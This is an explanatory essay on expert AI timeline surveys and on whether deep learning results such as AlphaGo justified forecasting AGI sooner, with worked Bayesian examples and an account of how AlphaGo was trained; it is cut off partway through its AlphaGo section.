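# Deep learning's rapid progress as evidence for shorter AI timelines: Go, supervised learning and reinforcement learning

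## Expert timelines and the learning methods behind the argument

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, usually near or above that of humans. Researchers and grant-makers use timelines to decide how urgent it is to prepare for advanced AI. Between 2016 and 2018, several of them argued that the dates experts usually gave were too late. They pointed to rapid progress in deep learning, a way of training large neural networks on data, which had produced sudden gains in image recognition, speech recognition, video games and the board game Go. Whether this progress is a good reason to shorten timelines depends partly on what the experts had forecast and how much thought they had given their forecasts.

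### What a timeline states

Nobody knows the date, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. The single year people quote is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened.

Two forecasters can give the same median date and still disagree widely about the chances of earlier and later dates. Suppose that in 2016 both give a median of 2050 for the decisive advance. The first thinks that every year carries the same 2% chance of it. The chance that it has come within n years is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% after ten years and reaches 50% after about 34. The second expects a long and fairly predictable programme of work, so she draws a bell curve around 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years, which gives a probability of under 1% by 2026. Only the first forecaster has reason to prepare at once, but a survey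 that recorded only medians would miss this difference. They also disagree about later dates, since she reaches 90% by about 2063 and he only around 2130.

### What is supposed to arrive

The main surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but the term's meaning has changed, so the definition needs as much care as the date. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, defined HLMI as a system that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, kept the term but defined it more strictly, saying that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A later survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a third wording, under which machines collectively perform almost all economically relevant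 tasks.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI with broad, human-level ability. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used Wikipedia's definition at the time, a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. The writer Scott Alexander gives a more testable definition in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He estimates a 25% chance of AGI in this sense by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A machine could meet his definition without being able to do physical work such as plumbing, and would then fail the Grace definition of HLMI.

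Karnofsky, writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, preferred to define "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI might take over the work behind most jobs or wages, but a system that only sped up science could also qualify, even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities. On his blog, Cold Takes, he later put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

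These differences in definition affect the forecast dates. A machine that does every task better than people can also do most professions as well as a typical person, so a consistent forecaster can't expect the first ability to arrive before the second. How far apart the dates fall depends on details that most definitions leave open. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tried to specify them in a short study of timelines for the same grant-maker. His definition required a machine that can do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list as well as the median worker in each, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He noted that someone interested in the job market might instead ask for 70% of occupations at human cost. Forecasters who give a year for "HLMI" could mean either of these very different machines.

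### The dates the experts gave

Müller and Bostrom, both at Oxford, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, when the deep-learning boom had barely begun. They asked by what year respondents would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Of 549 people, 170 replied. The median answers were:

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
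| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| "TOP100", the most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People tend to quote the bottom row, but it deserves the least trust. The AGI conferences drew people already committed to building general AI, and they supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The pooled median of 2040 is the same as theirs. Muehlhauser and Karnofsky both thought the TOP100 group the most useful, because its members were working AI scientists whom the pollsters had picked by an objective rule. That group's median, from 29 answers, was 2050. The Greek researchers' median was also 2050, but their 90% year was 23 years later than the TOP100's,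 a real example of two forecasts with the same median and different tails.

The average dates in the 90% column are also somewhat too early, because Müller and Bostrom left out the "never" answers. For the 90% question, 28 respondents ticked "never" instead of naming a year.

The second baseline comes from a larger and cleaner survey. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, worked with three academics to contact all 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. Each gave three points on a probability curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% after 9 years and 50% after 45 years, in 2061.

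That 45 is not quite the median answer, though it is often called that. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives a plain median of 40 years among respondents who were asked to name the year for an even chance, as Müller and Bostrom had asked. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, gave this as 2057 and noted that it was later than the medians of earlier surveys, which ranged from 2035 to 2050. She found this surprising after several years of fast progress, though less so given the stricter definition. The definition and the sample both changed between Müller and Bostrom's poll and the 2016 survey, so the later date does not show that researchers lost confidence.

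### How much the answers are worth

Grace and her colleagues asked a smaller group of respondents the same question in different words. These respondents first estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be fully automatable. They then named a job they expected to be among the last automated, and finally estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable. The averaged forecast for all occupations reached a 50% probability after 122 years, in 2138.

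Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents expected it 77 years later. The contradiction is starker in their forecasts for the next twenty years, where the median probability was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but a group with settled views would not give such different answers.

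It is still unclear why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found the gap again and listed possible explanations. Only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that science continues without disruption. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder. Some respondents may have pictured robots for the occupations and software for the tasks, or may have answered about adoption when the question was about feasibility. The gap remains in the newest survey, with forecasts of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

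A smaller change of wording also affected the answers. People asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years said 30%. These are two ways of asking for the same forecast, and Grace and colleagues knew of no evidence about which is more accurate, so they averaged the results.

Answers that shift this easily look made up on the spot, and the conditions encouraged that. The opening page of AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives 12 minutes as the expected time for the whole survey and requests "current best guesses". Karnofsky's main objection to all such surveys was that respondents answer off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts they could investigate. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, interprets the gap between 2061 and 2138 the same way, since many respondents had spent their careers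 on computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about the question in those terms. He suspects that they choose a distance that sounds reasonable. Muehlhauser similarly worried that ten years feels like the soonest defensible guess and more than fifty feels overconfident. The typical published forecast had in fact slipped by about one year per calendar year.

Who chooses to answer can also bias a survey. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 replies, 115 came from conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. To find out whether the majority who had not replied shared his view, Müller and Bostrom urged 28 of them by personal email to respond and got three more answers. These gave no sign that sceptics had stayed away, but three answers are weak evidence. The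 2016 survey has better evidence on this point. Its respondents and non-respondents differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin, which rules out a large bias from those traits but not from opinions about AI.

Even with a representative sample of conference authors, the average forecast would depend on where they had studied. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America expected it in 74. Nobody has shown that this gap reflects differences in knowledge of the subject, and neither seniority nor citation counts predicted respondents' forecasts.

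Karnofsky feared that survey dates could be wrong in either direction. They would be too early if enthusiasts answer more readily, and too late if respondents project past progress forward without allowing for how quickly money and people were then entering the field. Muehlhauser still found the surveys somewhat informative, because experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away and did not. His own 70% interval for its arrival ran from roughly 10 to 120 years.

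The strength of the claim that experts' forecasts were too slow depends on which experts it refers to, which answer they gave, and when they gave it. A forecast of 2138 is much easier to criticize as too slow than one of 2061. Grace and her colleagues collected their answers in May and June 2016, some two months after the program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol, so the forecasts already include any effect the match had on respondents' views.

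### How the machines learn

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means changing the weights until the formula's output is close to what the trainer wants. The simplest possible example has one weight and predicts a taxi fare by multiplying that weight by the distance. If the weight starts at 0.5, the formula predicts 1 euro for a 2-kilometre ride that cost 3 euros, so the squared error is 4. The slope of the error, found with calculus, is −8, which means that a larger weight would reduce the error. The training program raises the weight by a small fraction of the slope's size, say a tenth, which brings it to 1.3. The prediction is now 2.60 euros and the squared error 0.16. After a few more rounds the weight settles at 1.5, the price per kilometre, which the program has learned from the example without anyone entering it.

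Deep learning does this with networks of many layers and up to billions of weights. Each unit in a layer adds up the weighted outputs of the layer below and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Without this function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. A procedure called backpropagation finds the slope for every weight in one sweep from the output back to the input, and the program then adjusts all the weights together. Karnofsky described the approach as conceptually simple and usable across domains, but noted that it had needed decades of hardware improvement to become practical.

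Where the error comes from depends on the kind of learning.

In supervised learning, every training example is labelled with the right answer. A person labels thousands of photographs "platypus", "otter" and so on, the network assigns a probability to each label, and the error is large when the correct label gets a low probability. Labelling takes human time, and according to AI Impacts' notes to the 2016 questionnaire, deep networks often needed hundreds of examples for such a task, whereas a person can recognise a platypus after seeing one picture.

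Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without labels. For example, a network might see the sentence "She filled the kettle to make some tea" with the last word hidden. It assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the original text provides the correct answer, so nobody has to label it. Many researchers now call this kind of unsupervised learning self-supervised learning. In 2016 it was far from obvious that unsupervised learning would go well, and Karnofsky named it as a problem that might prove very difficult and slow the whole field down.

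In reinforcement learning, the program learns from rewards instead of right answers. In an Atari game, the network takes the screen as input and estimates, for each joystick move, the points still to come. The program makes a move, compares the estimate with the points it then won plus the estimate for the new screen, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. A good move may earn points only much later, so the program has to play an enormous amount. The first deep network of this kind beat professional game testers on 47% of the games, after hundreds of hours of play. By AI Impacts' figures, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself by 2016, while Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life.

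## The argument for shorter timelines, and how much a surprising result should count

On 27 January 2016 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion five games to none. Eliezer Yudkowsky posted about it on Facebook the same day. Over the next two and a half years Karnofsky, the staff of Yudkowsky's institute and a co-founder of the AI laboratory OpenAI each published a related argument. They disagree about what the evidence is and how much follows from it, and Karnofsky barely argued for shorter timelines.

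### The four texts

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on making advanced AI safe. In his post he argued that AlphaGo was a sign that little time remained. He warned that laypeople take alarm too easily, and did not count robotic cars or Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as such signs. By his account, AlphaGo had put computer Go at least a decade ahead of its trend using neural networks, in a game that is very hard for chess-style search and that human masters learn largely by intuition. Together with an earlier result, in which a single network design had learned many old computer games, this suggested to him that learning methods might be starting to generalise the way the human cortex does.

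He concluded that human intelligence is less complicated than people think and that current algorithms are touching on its foundations. He did not claim that deep learning would itself grow into AGI, and he gave no date or probability. He named a similar jump in computer programming as the next sign to watch for.

MIRI depends on donations and grants, and people have more reason to fund its work if AGI is near. Yudkowsky also had a theory at stake, since he already believed that AI can improve in jumps and counted AlphaGo as evidence for that view. His forecasting record has critics. The forum essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* grew out of its author's impression that some dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. The author then doubted that the examples could support so general a claim.

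Karnofsky's post of May 2016 is far longer and more cautious. He described two ways AI research might go. Each intellectual skill might need its own specialised insight, so that progress comes piecemeal, or a few broadly applicable methods might bring rapid progress on many skills at once. He thought much past progress fitted the first picture, but that deep learning had recently supplied some evidence for the second. His examples were image recognition, speech recognition, Go and the spread of deep learning to new kinds of task. But he called it "debatable" whether AlphaGo's play should have surprised anyone, given the money and hardware behind it.

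The rest of his case came from conversations with six early-career researchers who had been listing "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that machines could not do. The list did not look especially long, several of the problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky concluded that deep learning plus perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope might be enough for transformative AI. He estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years and considered that estimate moderately robust. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 1%.

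These numbers are consistent with the surveyed experts' estimates. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given 2024 as the year by which there was a 10% chance of HLMI. Karnofsky claimed at least a 10% chance by 2036, for an event he thought was mostly easier to bring about than HLMI. He was arguing against people who thought the chance was too small to plan for.

He disclosed that Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a major priority and would have ranked the cause lower without the 10% figure. He also disclosed that the advisers he relied on most, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were close friends of his, fairly junior, and not a representative sample of the field.

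Yudkowsky's colleagues shortened their timelines within the next year. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) lists four reasons. Three were that AI research was attracting more funding and talent, that leading groups had made AGI their stated goal, and that those groups looked more profitable. The fourth, and the only technical result, was AlphaGo. Within months it had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best, using relatively general algorithms and a great deal of computing power. This had required no new conceptual breakthrough, so the staff lowered their estimate of how many breakthroughs AI would need to rival people in other domains.

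They disagreed about dates. On average they gave AGI before 2035 a moderately higher probability than they had a year or two earlier, but collectively they still saw a "medium-to-high probability" that it would not have arrived by then. The post also discusses MIRI's finances. MIRI planned to spend $2.1–2.5 million in 2017, up from $1.75 million the year before, and its staff had spent the end of 2016 raising funds after missing their initial target.

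In June 2018, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told two US House subcommittees that AGI could come sooner than people commonly expected (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). By AGI he meant highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He pointed out that image recognition, translation, speech recognition and game-playing had improved through one technique, the neural network. The newest systems also needed less human-labelled data, and the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing much faster than Moore's law. He did not know whether this would be enough for AGI, and thought it unwise to be too confident either way.

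Tim Persons, who sat beside Brockman, was chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, and thought general AI unlikely for decades "if at all". In the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Representative Daniel Lipinski asks the two men to explain why their views differ. Brockman again cited the growth in computing power, but said it meant only that nobody could rule out AGI coming soon, not that it would. Persons answered that human intelligence is hard to imitate, especially while nobody can properly define it. Their positions are closer than they sounded, because someone can think an event unlikely without ruling it out, and neither man gave a probability.

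OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, preferably by building it, and a laboratory with that mission can recruit staff and raise money more easily if people believe AGI is within reach. The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced progress in the video game Dota 2, which Brockman described to the subcommittees. But his main request was only that governments measure how fast the field was moving.

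Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem*, drew a much stronger conclusion from the same evidence, arguing that superhuman AI was reasonably possible within five to ten years. He estimated that neural networks already matched people at the work done by 70% of the brain, and he saw no reason why the remaining 30% should be harder. That remainder included complex reasoning and language, so its size is a poor guide to how much work was left. Image recognition had gone from its first deep-learning success to human level in under three years. Shakirov allowed the same time for the step from a 2015 chatbot to human-level reasoning, which proved much too short.

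### The shared argument

Stripped of their differences, the four texts contain one argument:

1. Deep learning's results came sooner than well-informed people expected.
2. The methods are general, in that much the same networks and training procedures work for images, speech and games.
3. So few conceptual breakthroughs separate current methods from AGI.
4. Algorithms and computing power keep improving, so researchers will get through the remaining work quickly.
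5. Scores on tasks such as Go and image recognition track the abilities that matter for AGI.

If all of this is true, AGI is more likely in the next few decades than a forecaster who had overlooked it would think.

No single author defended every step of the argument. Yudkowsky relied on the surprise and on the generality of the methods, but not on growth in computing power. Brockman relied on generality and computing power. Karnofsky didn't need AlphaGo to be surprising, because his estimate depended much more on his advisers' list of open problems. All four authors mostly assumed that the task scores measured something relevant.

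The weakest step in the argument is the inference that few breakthroughs remain. Surprising results from general methods make this more plausible but don't establish it, since a win can surprise a forecaster either because the field is further along than she thought or because the task is easier than she thought. Yudkowsky (2017) made this point about Deep Blue in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Some people had expected that a computer chess champion would require progress towards AGI. When one arrived, they mostly learned that a machine can play superb chess with techniques that are of little use for anything else.

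### Trend break or easy scaling

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI drew different lessons from AlphaGo. In 2016, Yudkowsky was alarmed that it had jumped ahead of the trend, which he thought contradicted the idea that AI always improves along a smooth curve. In 2017, his colleagues wrote that AlphaGo was not a large conceptual advance, but they had been impressed that "contemporary techniques run into surprisingly few obstacles" when researchers scale them up to a task as hard for people as professional Go.

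Different facts would undermine the two versions. If AlphaGo was on trend once one allows for the hardware and effort behind it, there was no break in the trend for Yudkowsky to cite as evidence. The scaling version would still stand, because MIRI's staff had already granted that the program used a great deal of computing power. It is more vulnerable to the objection that Go is a poor sample of human work, since Go has fixed rules, both players see everything, and a program can practise against itself without limit. MIRI's staff had restricted the claim to tasks that rely as heavily on pattern recognition as Go does, which leaves out much of what a scientist or a manager does.

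The two versions also conflict, so an advocate can't count both in full. To the extent that a new insight produced the jump, other domains may each need a new insight too. The jump partly reflects increased spending to the extent that it came from known techniques and more hardware.

Another problem for the trend-break version is that people could have said something similar about earlier programs. When computers mastered checkers and then chess, an enthusiast might have claimed that search was the foundation of intelligence and that only better rules of thumb were missing. Yudkowsky answered that the method matters more than the win. Deep Blue's techniques were narrow, whereas AlphaGo looked to him like relatively general techniques applied to Go. This had brought him close to his colleagues' version by 2017, when he said the main lesson was that available techniques would go further towards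 generality than expected. He had also lowered his opinion of the human cortex, reasoning that if its general learning ability were very hard to match, Go was where that should have shown.

### What one result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should move a forecast. The forecaster estimates how probable the result was if few breakthroughs remain, and how probable it was if many remain. She divides the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio, then multiplies her previous odds that few remain by that ratio.

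In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that few breakthroughs remain before AGI. She gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years if few remain and 10% if many do, so her overall forecast is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. Then a program wins at Go, which she considers twice as likely if few breakthroughs remain as if many do. Her odds that few remain rise from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%, and her AGI forecast rises to 0.33 × 50% + 0.67 × 10%, or about 23%.

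| What she has seen | Chance that few breakthroughs remain | Chance of AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 18% |
| One result, ratio 2 | 33% | 23% |
| One result, ratio 5 | 56% | 32% |
| Two results, both counted at ratio 2 | 50% | 30% |
| Two results, the second largely predictable from the first | 36% | 24% |

Most of the disagreement about AlphaGo concerns the size of the ratio. Someone who thinks enough hardware was bound to master Go will put it near 1 and hardly change their forecast. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that Go required something like human intuition may put it at 5 or higher. None of the four texts gives a ratio, and MIRI's "moderately higher" is consistent with a range of them. Even if the forecaster became certain that few breakthroughs remain, her estimate would rise only to 50%, because she still doubts that researchers would make them in time.

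The bottom two rows show how easily she can count the same evidence twice. If the second result is independent of the first, each doubles her odds and her forecast rises to 30%. But AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, and an improved version beat Lee Sedol the following March. After the first win, the second was likely whether few or many breakthroughs remained. If she gives it a 90% chance with few remaining and 80% with many, it multiplies her odds by only 1.125, and she ends at 24%. Progress in image and speech recognition also drew on the same technique and the same hardware improvements, so it should count as more than one independent result, but fewer than the number of benchmarks.

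### Surprises chosen after the fact

So far the forecaster knew which result she was waiting for. Suppose instead that she follows ten fields, including Go, translation, robotics and driving. Each year, each field independently has a 20% chance of a startling success if few breakthroughs remain and a 10% chance if many do. One field has such a success, and she writes a post about it.

Taken alone, the success was twice as likely if few breakthroughs remained as if many did, which raises her forecast from 18% to 23%. But she would have written the same post about a success in any of the ten fields. The chance of at least one success was 89% with few breakthroughs remaining and 65% with many, a ratio of about 1.4, which raises her forecast only to 20%. Counting the nine fields where nothing happened lowers it to 16%, below where she began, because she should have expected two successes rather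 than one if few breakthroughs remained.

This objection applies to Karnofsky's list of results. His advisers chose the examples for how impressive, significant or surprising academic researchers found them, so the list can't show how often AI surprises people. Yudkowsky had a partial defence. He wrote that he had previously named a neural algorithm playing Go at a level sharply above trend as a warning sign. Naming the sign beforehand is the right method, but he did it in private conversation, so nobody else can check. His prediction about programming is a fairer test because he made it publicly and before the event.

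Even a forecaster who picks her examples fairly will see a selected sample, because machines solve the easier problems first. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that nobody knows in advance how much thought a task requires or how easily a machine can do without it, so the first impressive feats will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. This is a reason to treat any early success as weaker evidence than it first seems, though he thought AlphaGo was partly exempt because its methods were general.

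Disappointments should count as evidence too. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both excluded self-driving cars from their evidence in 2016, Karnofsky because progress on them had not much impressed researchers. Since they didn't count the progress, they can fairly ignore the delays. Brockman can't, because in 2018 he listed directing thousands of self-driving cars and drones across a city among the next things AI might do. Weeks earlier, Fiat Chrysler had announced that Waymo, Google's self-driving company, would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. The journalist Timothy B. Lee believed at the time that the technology was about to be commercialised on a large scale. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) compared the mood of the AI industry with that of the self-driving industry in 2018, as a warning.

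If a win would shorten a timeline, the absence of a win has to lengthen it. Say our forecaster thinks a Go win by a certain date has a 60% chance if few breakthroughs remain and a 30% chance if many do. A win raises her estimate from 18% to 23%, and no win lowers it to 15%. She gives the win a 36% chance overall, and the average of 23% and 15%, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is the 18% she started from. A forecaster who expects to raise her estimate whatever happens should have raised it already.

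The downward steps are easy to miss when a win is unlikely. If the two yearly chances of a win are 6% and 3%, the ratio is still 2, but a year without a win lowers her forecast by only 0.2 percentage points. People don't write posts about changes that small, although ten such years would lower her forecast to about 16%. Karnofsky came closest to considering evidence in both directions. He named findings that would have put him below 10%, such as a longer and more varied list of open problems or more pessimistic advisers, and others that would have moved him in that direction, such as surveys that gave a much later date for a 10% chance.

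### Smoke without a fire alarm

The fire-alarm essay came out in the autumn, and MIRI noted it in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). People had been proposing to wait to prepare for AGI until some event showed that it was near. Yudkowsky argued that no event short of AGI itself would show this.

He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. In five of the eight groups nobody reacted or reported it, even when it made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Each person looks round to see whether the others are worried, and sees people who are trying to look calm. A fire alarm lets people leave without embarrassment, because everybody knows that everybody has heard it.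 Smoke under a door doesn't have that effect, even though it is better evidence of fire than an alarm.

On this view, results like AlphaGo are like smoke, an ambiguous sign of how close AGI is that people will always be able to argue about. Someone who could watch a thousand Earths might learn that a computer Go champion reliably comes ten years before AGI. Yudkowsky wrote that neither he nor his readers knew this, and that anyone could reply that Go had turned out to be easy. He added that after the next breakthrough, it would be just as hard to guess how many more AGI needs.

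That last claim is hard to reconcile with the case for shorter timelines. His colleagues had treated AlphaGo as information about how many breakthroughs remain. If each advance leaves researchers as ignorant of that number as before, AlphaGo can't have lowered their estimate of it. On a milder reading, a result can shift the odds, as in the step from 18% to 23%, and still leave a very wide range. Yudkowsky probably meant something like this, since he wrote in the same essay that AlphaGo had changed his views significantly. But on that reading, the result that had so alarmed him in January 2016 justified only a moderate change in the forecast.

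Yudkowsky also attacked confidence in long timelines. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, one tentatively suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. Another tentatively suggested a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which the best recent result was 50 to 60%. A few months later a program reached about 70%, so the prediction still held but looked less safe. Yudkowsky inferred that the panel's confidence was not based on a model of future progress. He thought the same of most claims that AGI is near, so the anecdote supports more uncertain forecasts rather than earlier ones.

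Two historical examples were meant to support the same point. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, accepted the warning against such confident denials but thought these cases were weaker evidence than they look. The main reason is that they are a biased sample, because writers remember the eminent scientist who was wrong and have no reason to retell the forecasts that came true. Fermi's case would be weak even without this bias, since a person who is 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten.

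Grace (2021) replied at length to Yudkowsky's fire alarm metaphor in *Beyond fire alarms*. She agreed that some such bias is at work and that people are often less cautious when others are watching, but thought he had made the process too all-or-nothing. In her account, evidence builds up, discussion grows, and a few brave people risk looking foolish by speaking early, so a single alarm matters much less. This fits the arithmetic of updating, in which a forecaster moves a little with each result and never needs a decisive one. It leaves open whether a society that responds this gradually will respond in time.

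The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disagreed with Yudkowsky and proposed "canaries", achievements that would warn of human-level AI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post in reply, raised the concern that these achievements might come only shortly before AGI. To choose good canaries, a forecaster would need to know which achievements come well before AGI, and Yudkowsky complained that nobody knows this.

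### Who gains from a near date

In July 2019, Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, argued in *The AI Timelines Scam* that social and financial pressures push estimates towards early dates. She opened with an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret to avoid helping others build it sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie, because nobody can disprove it.

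Taylor's main evidence was historical. In 2009 Henry Markram predicted that his project would simulate a human brain within ten years, and the European Union later gave the Human Brain Project €1.3 billion. By 2013, Taylor wrote, many people already considered it a failure. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, which spent $400 million trying to build AI from massively parallel computers running logic programs. It fell well short, but fear of it led the United States to fund rival research, and some American computer scientists later admitted in private that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to get government money. Taylor saw the same pattern in the claim that somebody careless will build AGI soon, so careful people must build it first.

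She also thought the field silenced its critics. After Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of the 1960s, colleagues at MIT avoided being seen at lunch with him. When the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that deep learning could not reason, researchers told him to offer a solution of his own or to take his complaints to conferences instead of magazines.

Taylor's claims were more limited than her title suggests. She accepted that deep learning was a major advance, did not claim to be certain that AGI was more than 20 years away, and thought that most of the distortion came from motivated reasoning rather than conscious lies. In the essay, she did not try to assess the technical arguments.

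Commenters objected that "scam" suggests fraud, while the essay describes ordinary bias. They pointed out that incentives also favour long timelines. Researchers who had lived through an "AI winter", one of the slumps in funding that followed earlier bursts of hype, feared another and thought long timelines were more respectable. Several of the most famous deep learning researchers were then telling the press that AGI was nowhere near. One critic thought someone could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards late dates. Taylor disagreed, citing a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years as a sign that the pressure towards early dates was having large effects.

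The commenters had a better case for secrecy than her colleague acknowledged. A researcher who believes that combining two known techniques will produce AGI may bring it closer by naming them. One commenter proposed a compromise in which forecasters would publish their probabilities, the reasons they can share, and an estimate of how much the forecast depends on the reasons they can't share.

A person's statement is weaker evidence when they have an interest in making it, and the likelihood ratio shows how much weaker. If a laboratory would announce that AGI is within reach with a 90% chance when few breakthroughs remain and an 80% chance when many do, its announcement moves the hypothetical forecaster from 18% to about 19%. The same calculation applies to a professor who would call AGI distant in either case. It does not apply to AlphaGo's games, which anyone can study whatever they think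 of Yudkowsky or his donors. Of the four texts, Karnofsky's is the most vulnerable to Taylor's criticism, because so much of it rests on conversations he could not document, and he said he did not expect to convince outsiders. MIRI announced in 2017 that it would keep some of its research private for fear of hastening AGI, but its main stated reasons for shorter timelines were public, so others could dispute them.

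Six years after Taylor's essay, a reader returned to the discussion and said that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right about the direction.

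## Whether AlphaGo came ahead of schedule

AlphaGo was the main surprise that both Yudkowsky and MIRI cited. Judging whether it came early requires knowing how strong earlier Go programs were, where its extra strength came from, and who had made a forecast.

### Why Go resisted search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A chess program can play well by trying its moves, the replies, and the replies to those, then scoring the positions it reaches. According to Big Think, a player has about 35 moves to choose from in a typical chess position but about 250 in Go. Looking four moves ahead therefore means examining about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

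Go positions are also harder to score. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough estimate of who is ahead. In Go, a group of stones can look secure but turn out many moves later to be lost, and nobody could write a formula that judged this well. In 1997 the best program, Handtalk, won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a handicap of eleven extra stones at the start.

The programmer Rémi Coulom avoided the scoring problem in 2006 with a method he called Monte Carlo tree search. His program, Crazy Stone, played each position out to the end many times with mostly random moves, since a finished game can be scored just by counting. It gave more of its later trials to the moves that had won more often. Within a few years such programs reached the amateur dan grades, which run from 1 to about 7. Professionals have a separate, higher scale from 1 to 9 dan.

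Large amounts of hardware did not make the early versions much stronger. In 2008 MoGo ran on an 800-node supercomputer, yet the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* gives its estimated strength as only 2 to 3 amateur dan. The same history credits tree search with making good use of faster computers, but that benefit seems to have shrunk by 2016. According to ChessBase's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol history in the making*, doubling the processors no longer made much difference.

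### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind published its method in *Nature* in January 2016, and *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) gave a shorter account the same week. DeepMind's program kept Coulom's tree search but guided it with two neural networks, which the team trained in stages.

The team began with supervised learning. They trained a "policy network" on 30 million moves from the games of strong human players to give each possible move in a position a probability, with the human's actual move as the right answer. The move it rated most probable matched the human's 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%.

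Imitating people does not train a network to play better than they do, so the next stage was reinforcement learning. Copies of the policy network played thousands of games against each other, and the training program made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Silver and Hassabis wrote that the resulting network could defeat the leading Go programs without looking ahead. The abstract of the *Nature* paper makes the weaker claim that the networks played at about the level of those programs.

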